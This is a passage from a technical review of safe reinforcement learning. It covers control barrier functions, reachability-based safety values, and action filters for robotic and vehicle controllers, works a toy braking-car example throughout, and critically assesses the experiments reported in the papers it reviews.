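| Hold speed | (3, 2) | 2 | permitted | forbidden |
| Accelerate | (2, 3) | −1 | forbidden | forbidden |

With α = 1, the condition only forbids leaving the safe set. A smaller α makes the car slow down earlier and cover less distance. With α = 0.25, a car that starts farther away can never bring h below 3 on this coarse grid, so it stops at least three cells short of the wall. From h = 3, the next lower value is 2, but the condition requires at least 2.25. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) adds the same kind of condition to a predictive controller.

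In discrete time and without disturbances, the undiscounted safety value is always a barrier function. The safety Bellman equation implies that V(s) is at most the highest V(s′), so the safest action never lowers V and satisfies the barrier condition for every α. In continuous time, the condition depends on the slope of h. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee et al., 2021) shows that the safety value is then a barrier function if it is differentiable.

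Safety values often have kinks, where the slope is undefined. *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) extends the definition to continuous functions with kinks, such as 1 − |x|. It proves that this wider class contains exactly the continuous functions that guarantee the system stays in the set and approaches its boundary at a limited speed.

The raw margin is usually not a barrier function. With h = d and α = 1, a driver at (2, 3) may brake to (0, 2), where h is 0. Every action from there takes the car past the wall, so none is permitted.

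A function can also fail the test when its non-negative region lies entirely inside the safe set. If an engineer requires the car to stay at least v cells from the wall, then h = d − v. Every state with d ≥ v is safe, but from (3, 3) even full braking leads to (1, 2), where h is −1. The rule therefore permits no action at (3, 3), even though the car can still avoid the wall.

Doubling the required distance fixes this. With h = d − 2v, braking changes h by 3 − v, which is never negative for this car, and a parked car can stay parked. The function is therefore valid for every α, but it covers only part of the safe set. From (5, 3) the driver could still stop safely, but h is −1 there, so the function gives no guarantee. A driver who starts inside the smaller region can never come within two cells of the wall. With the safety value and α = 1, the same driver could go two cells further, right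 up to the wall.

Choi and colleagues note that hand-made barrier functions often cover less than the largest safe set. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, motivate learning barrier functions from data by noting that engineers find them difficult to design and do not know the largest safe set in advance.

Choi and colleagues also propose a control barrier-value function, which multiplies later margins by a factor that grows with time. A discrete version would be

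B(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of B(s′)/(1 − α)}.

The best action then satisfies B(s′) ≥ (1 − α)B(s), so the barrier condition is built into the equation. For a chosen time span, the function is non-negative at exactly the states from which the system can stay safe for that long.

El-Hajj and colleagues present their operator as the counterpart of this function, but the two exponents have opposite signs. Choi and colleagues' factor grows with time, which relaxes the requirement on later margins and lets the system approach the boundary gradually. However, the growing factor does not provide the convergence that learning algorithms rely on, because dividing by 1 − α in the discrete version above can enlarge the difference between two guesses. El-Hajj and colleagues get this convergence from a factor that shrinks with time, which makes the update a contraction.

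### Safety values as constraints in reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues' reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) combines the safety value with an ordinary reward. It maximises the expected return while requiring V^π(s) ≥ 0 in every starting state inside the largest safe set. V^π is the smallest margin under the agent's own policy π, so the agent may approach the boundary when the task requires it. No policy can meet the requirement from starting states outside the safe set, so there the method minimises the worst violation.

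Like SRMPC, RCRL learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. The multipliers rise to a preset maximum in states where the constraint cannot be met, so the algorithm does not need the safe set beforehand. It updates the value functions fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. Yu and colleagues prove that this converges to a locally optimal policy, assuming finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions. They estimate the safety value with the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues.

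In the first experiment, the agent controlled the acceleration of a point mass on a line, much like the braking car with continuous position and speed. The learned safe set closely matched the one from a numerical Hamilton–Jacobi solver, while a predictive controller with barrier constraints found a smaller set.

In the second experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a circle while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. Parts of the circle lay outside this band, so perfect tracking would have broken the constraint. Over five training runs, RCRL learned to avoid violations and tracked the circle well where it lay inside the band. A method with a barrier constraint also avoided violations, but its drone only moved horizontally. A Lagrangian method and a fixed-penalty method earned higher returns by letting the drone leave the band.

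On three Safety Gym tasks with up to 112 observation variables, RCRL satisfied the constraints best, with returns similar to or higher than those of the barrier methods. However, it violated the constraints more often early in training because it explores the boundary of the safe set.

The barrier methods in the drone and Safety Gym experiments apply the barrier condition directly to the constraint function, using the raw margin as h. Since the raw margin is usually not a valid barrier function, their poor results are stronger evidence against this choice of h than against barrier functions in general.

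Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that the smallest margin over a run gives too little guidance once the system has failed. Suppose a drone is two metres outside its permitted area. Its smallest margin is −2 whether it flies straight back or moves to one metre outside and hovers there for the rest of the run, so RCRL does not favour returning.

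They also object that RCRL assumes deterministic transitions. If the car's brakes slip once in a hundred attempts and the safety Bellman equation averages V(s′) over the possible next states, a positive value no longer rules out failure. The car at (1, 1), for example, has a value of about 0.99, although two slips in a row would make it crash.

RESPO learns φ(s), the probability that the system will ever fail starting from state s. This probability is 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere it is the average of φ(s′) over the possible next states s′. For a driver who always brakes, φ is 0.01 at (0, 1), 0.0199 at (1, 2) and 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297 at (3, 3).

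RESPO uses φ for the safest policy to weigh two goals. It gives weight 1 − φ to maximising the return while requiring an expected discounted cost of zero, and weight φ to minimising that cost. The method therefore goes back to a sum of costs, which counts every step the drone spends outside its area and so favours returning. Ganai, Gong and colleagues prove that, in deterministic problems, the best policy returns to the safe set whenever some policy can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

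They compared RESPO with eight other algorithms in six simulated environments. In one, a robot had to reach specific buttons while avoiding moving obstacles. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO there but had over three times as many violations. On a running task with a "half-cheetah", RESPO had no violations and earned the highest reward of the safety methods. It did not reach zero violations in every environment.

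Further tests in four of the environments help explain these results. Adding φ to RCRL but keeping the minimum led to very high costs. Requiring zero cost everywhere without φ made violations rare, but the agent earned almost no reward. The combination worked better than either part alone, though raising or lowering the learning rate for φ reduced its reward.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combines the reward and safety objectives into one value function. Roughly, it caps the expected task return at the safety value of the agent's current policy. Where the cap applies, the agent improves its safety instead of its return. Comparing the two values requires putting safety margins in metres and units of reward on a common scale, and the choice of scale affects how much of the safe set remains available for the task. The safety value also changes abruptly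 whenever the preferred action changes, so the method learns it faster than the joint value. In tests with adversarial disturbances, the trained policies had almost no violations.

### Errors in learned safety values

A neural network only approximates the safety value, and a small error near the boundary can change its sign. Suppose a learned function differs from the right-hand side of Fisac and colleagues' equation by at most ε in every state. Because the update is a contraction, the function's largest error e satisfies e ≤ ε + γe, so e is at most ε/(1 − γ).

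A discount factor closer to 1 makes the exact solution's sign more reliable but weakens this bound. At (2, 3), the bound guarantees the correct sign if ε is below 0.061 when γ = 0.9, but only if ε is below about 0.0096 when γ = 0.99. Training does not directly control ε. Yu and colleagues, for example, minimise the mean squared mismatch over sampled states, which can be small even if the mismatch is large in a few rarely visited states.

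Barrier functions have a similar bound. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) studies controllers designed with a simplified, learned representation of the system. If its errors weaken the barrier condition to

h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) − ε,

the system stays in the slightly larger set where h ≥ −ε/α. At the edge of this set, the condition gives h(s′) ≥ (1 − α)(−ε/α) − ε = −ε/α, so the system cannot go any further. With ε = 0.1, h can fall to −0.1 if α = 1, but to −0.4 if α = 0.25. The more cautious setting therefore allows a larger overshoot if the errors persist. A designer can compensate by keeping h at least ε/α higher, which makes the permitted region smaller.

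Researchers can compare a learned set with the true set only when they can compute the true set, usually for small problems. El-Hajj and colleagues found close agreement with numerical solutions, as Yu and colleagues did for the point mass. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues also simulated many runs to test two larger systems that had no available exact solution. To keep a strict guarantee for such systems, they treat the learned policy as untrusted and check it during operation with a model-based supervisor. The guarantee then depends on the model and the supervisor instead of the network's accuracy.

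## What happens when a safety filter is built into the decision process?

When a designer treats a safety filter as part of the environment, the agent faces an ordinary MDP in which no action leads to failure. If the filter blocks only actions that would take the system out of the safe set, the best policy in this filtered MDP achieves the same return as the best safe policy in the original problem. A stricter filter is just as safe but can lower the best possible return, however long the agent trains.

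### One form for four kinds of filter

A safety filter is a map φ that takes the current state s and the agent's proposed action a, and returns the action φ(s, a) that the system executes. Hsu and colleagues divide this map into a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention rule. The monitor may pass an action only if the fallback policy could keep the system safe starting from every possible next state. If the fallback policy's own action would pass the monitor, the intervention rule must also choose an action that passes.

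For the car with reliable brakes, the fallback is full braking. At state (5, 2), braking and holding speed pass the filter's check, but accelerating fails. If every executed action passes, the driver can always stop, whatever the task policy proposes. The fallback must remain available even if the filter never uses it.

These definitions have a small gap if read literally, because a monitor could pass one action and then reject every action in the next state, including the fallback. The definitions would then allow the intervention rule to select any action. Common filters prevent this by executing the fallback whenever the check fails, or by using a check that at least one action always passes.

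| Filter | A proposal passes if | Otherwise the system executes | Requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability filter | every possible next state has a safety value of at least 0 | the action with the highest worst-case safety value | a safety value function and a model of the next state |
| Barrier-function filter | it satisfies the barrier condition | the closest action that satisfies the condition | a valid barrier function and a model of the motion |
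| Predictive filter | a simulation of the proposal followed by the fallback reaches a terminal safe set without failing | the fallback action | a model, a fallback and a terminal safe set |
| Logic-based shield | the system can still obey its rules afterwards | another action that passes | a finite model and rules in temporal logic |

Reachability filters leave the agent the most freedom, but the system can switch back and forth between the task policy and the fallback if the task policy keeps driving the system toward the boundary of the safe set. Barrier-function filters allow smoother corrections. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

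Predictive filters avoid computing a safe set in advance. For the car, the terminal set can be the parked states. If the simulation includes three braking steps, the filter accepts exactly the safe actions, since the car needs at most three steps to stop. With only two braking steps, it rejects every action that results in speed 3, even far from the wall, so a short horizon makes this filter too cautious. The predictive controllers that Yang and colleagues tested were not cautious enough, because they did not require the plan to end in a safe state.

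Some predictive filters optimise a whole plan instead of simulating a fixed fallback. They look for a plan that reaches the terminal set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. If no such plan exists, the filter continues with the last one it found.

Logic-based shields can enforce rules about sequences of events, such as waiting at a red light until it turns green. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe an early shield by Alshiekh and colleagues that turns such rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states. The automaton's state records the relevant history, so when it is added to the state of the decision process, the shield is again a function of state and action. The time needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, which limits the method to small problems.

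All four kinds depend on knowing the current state. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter on a real machine has to meet control deadlines and use sufficiently recent state estimates.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues classify methods by how they change the agent's actions. Replacement replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, such as the fallback or a random safe action. Projection replaces it with the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions, so its choice needs no correction.

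Suppose that at (5, 2) the car's policy brakes with probability 0.2, holds speed with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.5. Only accelerating is unsafe. The methods lead to different probabilities for the executed action:

| Method | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Replacement by braking | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
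| Projection | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Masking | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Replacement is the least demanding because it needs only one known safe action. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions and an optimisation problem that the computer can solve at every step. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, which is easy to list for the car's three actions but hard to describe when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues propose a masking method for continuous actions that rescales the full range of actions to fit inside the safe range, but it works only if both ranges are boxes with the same centre.

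Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used the same safe set for all three methods and ran each configuration with five training algorithms and ten random seeds. No filtered agent violated the constraints, but the unfiltered agents did, even after training converged. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection.

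Projection moves an unsafe proposal only as far as the edge of the safe range, which can leave few safe actions for the next step. If the driver at (5, 2) proposes accelerating twice, projection leads to (3, 2) and then (1, 2), where only braking is safe. Replacing the first proposal with braking leads to (4, 1), where all three actions are safe. The pendulum and the drone had to stay near a balance point inside the safe set, so keeping away from the set's edge also helped with the task. The ranking may differ for tasks like the car's, where the reward lies towards the edge.

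### The filtered MDP

Oh and colleagues define a safety-critical MDP as an MDP with a failure set F, in which the agent maximises its expected discounted return subject to

Pr(sₜ ∉ F for every t) = 1.

Let Ω\* be the safe set. An action is safe in a state of Ω\* if every next state it could lead to is also in Ω\*. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the requirement from every state in Ω\* exactly when it chooses only safe actions there. Any other action might take the system out of Ω\*, where no policy can rule out failure. Safety depends only on which next states are possible, though their probabilities still affect the return.

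For every state in Ω\*, a perfect filter returns a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The same problem can have several perfect filters. At (5, 2), for example, one may replace a proposed acceleration with braking and another may replace it with holding speed.

The filtered MDP has Ω\* as its set of states. Its transition probabilities and rewards are those of the executed action:

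P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)),

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

At (3, 3), only braking is safe, so all three proposals lead to (1, 2) with a reward of 2. The agent needs no information about the filter and observes only that the accelerator doesn't work in that state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) contrasts this arrangement with one in which the filter is part of the policy.

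The theorem that Oh and colleagues prove has three parts:

1. Every run stays in the safe set during training, whichever learning algorithm the designer uses.
2. If an algorithm converges on discounted MDPs with bounded rewards and unchanging transition probabilities, it also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible from every state, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is safe in the original problem and within ε of the best safe policy.

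The safety claim follows by induction over steps, since a run starts in the safe set and the filter only executes actions that keep it there. Convergence carries over because the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP with bounded rewards, so an existing convergence proof applies with P_φ and r_φ in place of P and r.

Optimality takes a little more work. In the filtered MDP, the Bellman equation for the best value is

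V(s) = max over all proposals a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)],

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. In the safety-critical MDP, the maximum covers only the safe actions. But the outputs of a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions, so both maximums cover the same choices. At (5, 2), a filter that turns acceleration into holding speed gives the agent the choices brake, hold and hold. The best of these is the same as the best of brake and hold. The two equations are therefore identical, and because their updates are contractions, they have the same unique solution. A policy's return in the filtered MDP also equals the return of its executed actions in the original problem, which completes the proof.

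The optimality argument holds even if the filter isn't perfect, as long as it maps some proposal to each safe action. For example, a filter that rescales all proposals to cover the whole safe range isn't perfect by the definition, because it changes even safe proposals, but the best return is the same.

Because a perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, designers can also penalize the agent for each intervention without changing the best possible return. The agent can directly propose the safe action the filter would execute, getting the same result without the penalty. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, agents learned better with this penalty.

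### What the theorem assumes

Besides a perfect filter, Oh and colleagues assume that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the transition probabilities, rewards and filter do not change over time. They also require the safe set to be nonempty and closed, the state and action spaces to be Borel spaces (a broad class that includes finite sets and ordinary continuous spaces), and the functions involved to be measurable, so that the expectations are well defined. For convergence, the learning algorithm's own requirements, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, must also hold in the filtered MDP. Training with neural networks usually has no convergence guarantee to carry over to the filtered MDP.

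It is a strong assumption that a random system has a useful perfect filter. If the car's brakes can slip, only the parked states are safe, so the perfect filter never lets the car start. The theorem still holds, but the best safe return is 0.

Starting in the safe set matters because the definition does not cover other states. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a learned filter that chooses the action with the least predicted harm when no action is safe. In simulation, a humanoid robot with this filter learned to fall away from an area representing a person when it was pushed too hard to keep its balance.

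The theorem also requires the filter to stay fixed. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second agent that decides when to take control from the first and is penalized each time it does. Each agent's situation changes as the other learns, so the problem is a Markov game (a decision process with several agents) rather than an MDP with a fixed filter, and the theorem does not apply.

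In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the optimality result to competitions between two players, each with a fixed perfect filter. They prove that an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe actions. The reasoning is similar, since a player who could gain from another safe action could already have proposed it in the filtered game. The result does not cover opponents willing to act unsafely.

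Oh and colleagues conclude that filtering does not lower the performance that an agent can eventually reach. This is true compared with the best safe policy, but not compared with an agent that has no safety requirement. From (3, 3), the filtered driver earns 2.9, while a driver with no limit earns 3. The strict safety requirement causes this loss, and the theorem shows that a perfect filter does not increase it.

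### A filter that is too strict

The optimality result fails if the filter blocks safe actions. One such filter uses the barrier function h = d − 2v, which requires the car to stay at least 2v cells from the wall. From (6, 3), the driver with a perfect filter can hold speed once and then brake, covering 3, 2 and 1 cells. With γ = 0.9, the return is 3 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 5.61.

Under the stricter rule, holding speed would lead to (3, 3), where the rule requires the car to be six cells from the wall, so the driver has to brake to (4, 2). The driver must then brake again to (3, 1), may hold speed to (2, 1), and then has to stop. The return is 2 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 3.71, about a third less. More training cannot close the gap, because no sequence of proposals brings the car closer than two cells to the wall. If the driver were rewarded only for reaching the wall, it would receive no reward under the stricter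 filter.

In the proof, the filter can now output only some of the safe actions, so the maximum in the Bellman equation is over fewer actions. The safety and convergence claims still hold, but the best filtered return cannot exceed the best safe return. The two returns are equal when some best safe policy never needs a blocked action.

A filter that uses the largest safe set can still be too strict if it limits how quickly the car may approach the boundary, as the barrier condition does with α = 0.25.

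Zhang and colleagues measured how much a mismatched filter hurts performance on a problem much like the braking car. A point on a line, with limited acceleration, had to stay within one unit of the origin, although the reward favoured positions further out. They could calculate the best safe controller exactly, and its return was −219.37.

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
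| Best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| Agent trained with an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Agent trained with a simplified barrier filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Agent trained with a simplified barrier filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |
| Agent trained with the learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |

The exact filter let the agent almost match the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. The simplified filter left out the limit on acceleration. With a cautious setting, it lowered the return by about 10 percent and still allowed some failures, and with a loose setting, no episode stayed safe. Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to their method but note that its guarantee does not cover a learned filter, which is only approximately correct.

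The agent also has to train with the filter it will use later. In the car example, a driver trained without a filter accelerates at (5, 2), because covering 3 cells and then 2 before crashing earns 4.8, while the best safe drive earns 4.61. If a designer then adds a filter that replaces unsafe actions with braking, the driver covers 1, 2, 1 and 1 cells and earns about 4.34. Training with this filter would have taught the driver to hold speed at (5, 2) and earn 4.61. A projection filter happens to turn this driver's proposals into the best safe drive here, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in general.

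The loss in return can be much larger. On a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car circles inside walls, Zhang and colleagues' method had a return of 19.20. When they did not train the policy through the filter, the return fell to 8.96, averaged over three training runs, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100 to 98.4 percent.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In Goal, the car had to reach a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible while staying inside the wall. The car observed 72 variables in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a numerical solver to compute the exact safe set.

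They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a safety value function and a fallback policy, and built two filters from them. The value-based filter checks the learned safety value. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car comes almost to a stop without failing.

They trained a task policy with each filter using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared the results with CPO and with unfiltered SAC, where a violation ended the episode. They ran each method with five random seeds. The main comparison covered 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

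The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than both baselines. CPO had the most in Goal and unfiltered SAC the most in Circle.

In Goal, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC, while CPO was well behind. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest return. Oh and colleagues also ran CPO until it converged. It then matched the other methods in Goal. In Circle, it matched unfiltered SAC and the agent with the value-based filter, but its return was still lower than that of the agent with the rollout-based filter.

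The step and violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. According to the paper's appendix, the safety policy was trained beforehand for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the task policy used for Goal and about 13 times as many as it used for Circle. Oh and colleagues do not report how often the car failed during that earlier training, although learning where failure is unavoidable probably required many crashes. The result supports training an agent for safety in a simulator first, so that it can then learn its task without further violations, but does not show that filtering needs less data or causes fewer crashes overall. A designer can spread the initial training over many tasks by reusing the filter, but only if the failure set and the laws of motion stay the same.

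The rollout-based filter also uses the simulator while the task policy trains. It simulates up to 100 steps per decision, so it may use up to 10 million extra steps in Goal and 15 million in Circle. Unfiltered SAC does not have this extra access to the simulator. The filter's safety guarantee depends on these simulations being accurate, which they are when the filter is tested in the same simulator.

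For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose the one with the highest return and the fewest violations. The comparison uses the same measures, so the reported results may somewhat overstate the filter's performance. They apparently did not select settings for the baselines in a similar way.

The comparison with CPO is harder to interpret. According to the main text, the networks are the same size, but the appendix lists two layers of 64 units for CPO and two layers of 256 for SAC. CPO also learns only from data collected with its current policy, whereas SAC reuses old data and typically needs fewer steps. A short training run therefore favours SAC, with or without a filter. Comparing filtered with unfiltered SAC better isolates the filter's effect. In Goal, filtered SAC has fewer violations and about the same return.

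The returns do not directly test the optimality claim, because nobody knows the best safe return for these tasks. The filters are also imperfect. The rollout-based filter rejects safe actions whenever its fallback cannot bring the car almost to a stop within 100 steps. An unfiltered agent could follow any safe policy too, so this filter's lead over unfiltered SAC in Circle cannot come from a higher optimum. Unfiltered SAC probably had not found its best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing unproductive exploration near the wall. That would affect learning speed, which the theorem does not cover.

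## Should a filter count as part of the environment or of the policy?

A filter can count as part of either the environment or the policy, because the best achievable return is the same. The choice still affects training because it changes the gradients the agent learns from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), compares the two arrangements for projection filters, which replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

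### Two decision processes for one filter

Let a be the action the agent proposes and u = φ(s, a) the action the system executes. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Under this assumption, each proposed action has exactly one closest safe action.

If the filter belongs to the environment, the agent learns an unfiltered policy π in the filtered MDP:

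M_env: actions a, next state from P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)), reward r(s, φ(s, a)).

If the filter belongs to the policy, the environment stays as it was and receives only safe actions:

M_pol: actions u, next state from P(s′ | s, u), reward r(s, u).

Both processes have the same discount factor and the same states, those with at least one safe action. In M_pol, the filter is the last layer of the policy network. The earlier layers compute a proposal, and the filter solves the projection problem to output the safe action closest to it. The training algorithm can differentiate through this layer to calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action.

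Markgraf and colleagues prove that M_env and M_pol have the same optimal value in every state. In both, the network proposes an action based on the state, the filter converts the proposal into an executed action, and that action leads to a reward and a next state. The same network therefore produces the same runs and return whether the filter counts as part of the policy or the environment. The filter also leaves safe proposals unchanged, so the agent in M_env can reproduce any safe policy by proposing its actions directly.

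This theorem makes weaker assumptions than the one by Oh and colleagues, which requires a filter that permits every safe action. Markgraf and colleagues compare two uses of the same filter, so a filter that is too strict lowers the optimum equally for both.

### When the updates are identical

Most training algorithms for continuous actions are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned value function that guides the actor's updates. In some of these methods, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic), the policy is stochastic and the critic V(s) depends only on the state. The actor then follows the gradient

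E[Â ∇log π(a | s)],

where the advantage estimate Â measures how much better a run went than the critic predicted. It is a weighted sum of r + γV(s′) − V(s) over the current step and later ones. It uses only states and rewards, so it is the same whether the algorithm records the proposal or the executed action.

The other factor, log π(a | s), looks harder to transfer. Suppose the safe actions range from −1 to 1 and the agent draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Half of the proposals are above 1, and the filter changes them to 1. The executed action therefore equals 1 with probability one half, so its distribution has no ordinary density there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020), Gros, Zanon and Bemporad prove that the algorithm can avoid this problem and get an unbiased gradient by using the log-probability of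 the original proposal together with the advantage of the executed action.

With this formula, M_pol and M_env have the same gradient. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that if both versions start with the same parameters and settings, every update is identical and they end with the same policy. This also requires both versions to draw the same random numbers. For these algorithms, it makes no practical difference whether the filter counts as part of the environment or of the policy.

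### Where the gradient disappears

The two arrangements can differ for deterministic policies, which output a single proposal a = π(s). The critic now estimates Q, the expected return after a given action in a given state, and the actor changes its parameters θ in the direction that raises Q. The gradients are

environment: E[∇π(s) · ∇Q_env(s, a)],

policy: E[∇π(s) · ∇φ(s, a) · ∇Q_pol(s, u)],

where ∇π is taken with respect to θ, ∇φ and ∇Q_env with respect to the proposal, and ∇Q_pol with respect to the executed action.

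In a one-step task with safe actions from −1 to 1 and a reward of −(u − 0.5)², the best action is 0.5. The filter maps proposals of 3 and 5 to 1, so both earn −0.25. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. In M_env, the exact critic has zero slope for all proposals above 1, so the actor gets no gradient there. In M_pol, the critic has a slope of −1 at u = 1, which correctly favours a smaller action. But the filter's output does not change when the proposal moves from 3 to 2.9, so ∇φ is zero, and so is its product with the critic's slope.

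With several action variables, ∇φ is the filter's Jacobian matrix, and it loses rank. Gros and colleagues show that it removes every direction perpendicular to an active constraint. If two action variables must each lie between −1 and 1, the filter turns the proposal (3, 0.2) into (1, 0.2), and the agent can still learn how to change the second variable. The filter turns (3, 5) into the corner (1, 1). The Jacobian is then zero, so the agent learns nothing about either variable.

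The two gradients are equal by the chain rule when both critics are exact, since Q_env(s, a) = Q_pol(s, φ(s, a)). They differ because of errors in the critics. A neural network trained on sampled proposals usually smooths out the sharp bend at the edge of the safe range, which can leave a useful slope outside it. The filter's Jacobian is computed exactly, so it is zero there however inaccurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage when the filter is part of the policy.

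The braking car does not have this problem because the agent can list its actions and compare their values without needing a gradient, even though all three proposals lead to braking at (3, 3). Aliasing hurts methods that improve a policy by small steps. Proving that two restatements share an optimum therefore does not show how easily a given algorithm will find it in each.

Stochastic policies can have this problem too. If the mean proposal in the example is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, only about 3 proposals in 100,000 fall below 1. Nearly every proposal has the same result, so the agent learns almost nothing, whether the filter counts as part of the environment or of the policy.

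### Penalties for interventions

The usual remedy in M_env is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes the action:

r(s, u) − w‖a − u‖².

With w = 0.1, a proposal of 3 incurs a penalty of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, and a proposal of 5 incurs 0.1 × 4² = 1.6. Their values are now −0.65 and −1.85, so the critic's slope now leads back towards the safe range.

The agent now maximises its expected return minus the expected discounted sum of penalties. This lowers the score of every policy that relies on the filter. The penalties don't change the best score if the agent can represent any deterministic policy, because it then doesn't need the filter to intervene.

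A policy that has to keep exploring cannot entirely avoid the penalty. Suppose the reward equals the executed action, so the best action is 1, and proposals have a fixed standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, raising the mean proposal always increases the expected reward. With w = 0.1, the best mean is about 1.86 and the average executed action is 0.89. With w = 2, the best mean is about 0.47 and the average executed action is 0.31. A large penalty keeps the agent away from the edge of the safe range even when the best action is at the edge.

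In M_pol, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the lost directions, because the critic's gradient still passes through the filter's Jacobian. Earlier work adds w‖a − u‖² directly to the actor's loss. This per-sample term acts on the proposal without passing through the filter, but it does not account for later penalties and shrinks to zero at the edge. In the example, it moves a proposal of 3 down towards 1. Just outside the edge, the term has almost no slope and the filter's Jacobian is still zero, so small steps may never move the proposal on to 0.5.

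Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties from the actor's proposed action. The actor is trained with gradients from both critics. The task critic's gradient passes through the filter, while the penalty critic's gradient bypasses it. Because the penalty critic accounts for later interventions, it can also push proposed actions into the interior of the safe set.

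### The experiments by Markgraf and colleagues

Markgraf and colleagues tested the arrangements on four simulated tasks:

- **Pendulum:** keep a pendulum upright.
- **Quadrotor:** hold a drone with two thrusters at a fixed point in a vertical plane, despite disturbances.
- **Navigation:** move a robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always lies between start and goal.
- **Energy:** run a building's battery and heat pump so that electricity costs stay low and the indoor temperature stays near a target.

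They trained deterministic policies with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) and stochastic ones with A2C. They trained each configuration seven times and evaluated the runs on ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms' settings without a filter, kept those settings for all filtered versions, and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the mean returns for TD3 (higher is better), using the best of the four weights where a weight applies.

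| Task | Environment, plain | Environment, penalty | Policy, plain | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy-side filter did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its training runs failed to converge. The per-sample loss and the penalty critic each removed most of this deficit. In the paper's statistical tests, at least one of the two improved versions always matched or beat the environment-side filter with a penalty.

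The penalty critic had the higher return on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where good actions are often well inside the safe set. The per-sample loss did better on navigation, where the shortest path runs close to an obstacle and the best safe action is usually on the edge of the safe set.

The comparison somewhat favours the policy side, which had two remedies with four weights each, while the environment side had one remedy with four weights. The table reports the best of these, chosen by test return. The results also vary widely, with standard deviations of about 20 on the navigation task. For the per-sample loss on the energy task, the paper lists identical returns and intervention counts for TD3 and A2C at all four weights, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

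For the same number of training steps, the policy-side filter also needed about 3.5 times as much computing time as the environment-side filter on the navigation task and about 12 times as much on the energy task, mostly to calculate the filter's Jacobian. With the same computing time, a designer could train an environment-side agent for many more steps. Markgraf and colleagues therefore recommend the plain environment-side filter as a strong starting point, and the improved policy-side versions where the gain justifies the extra computing time.

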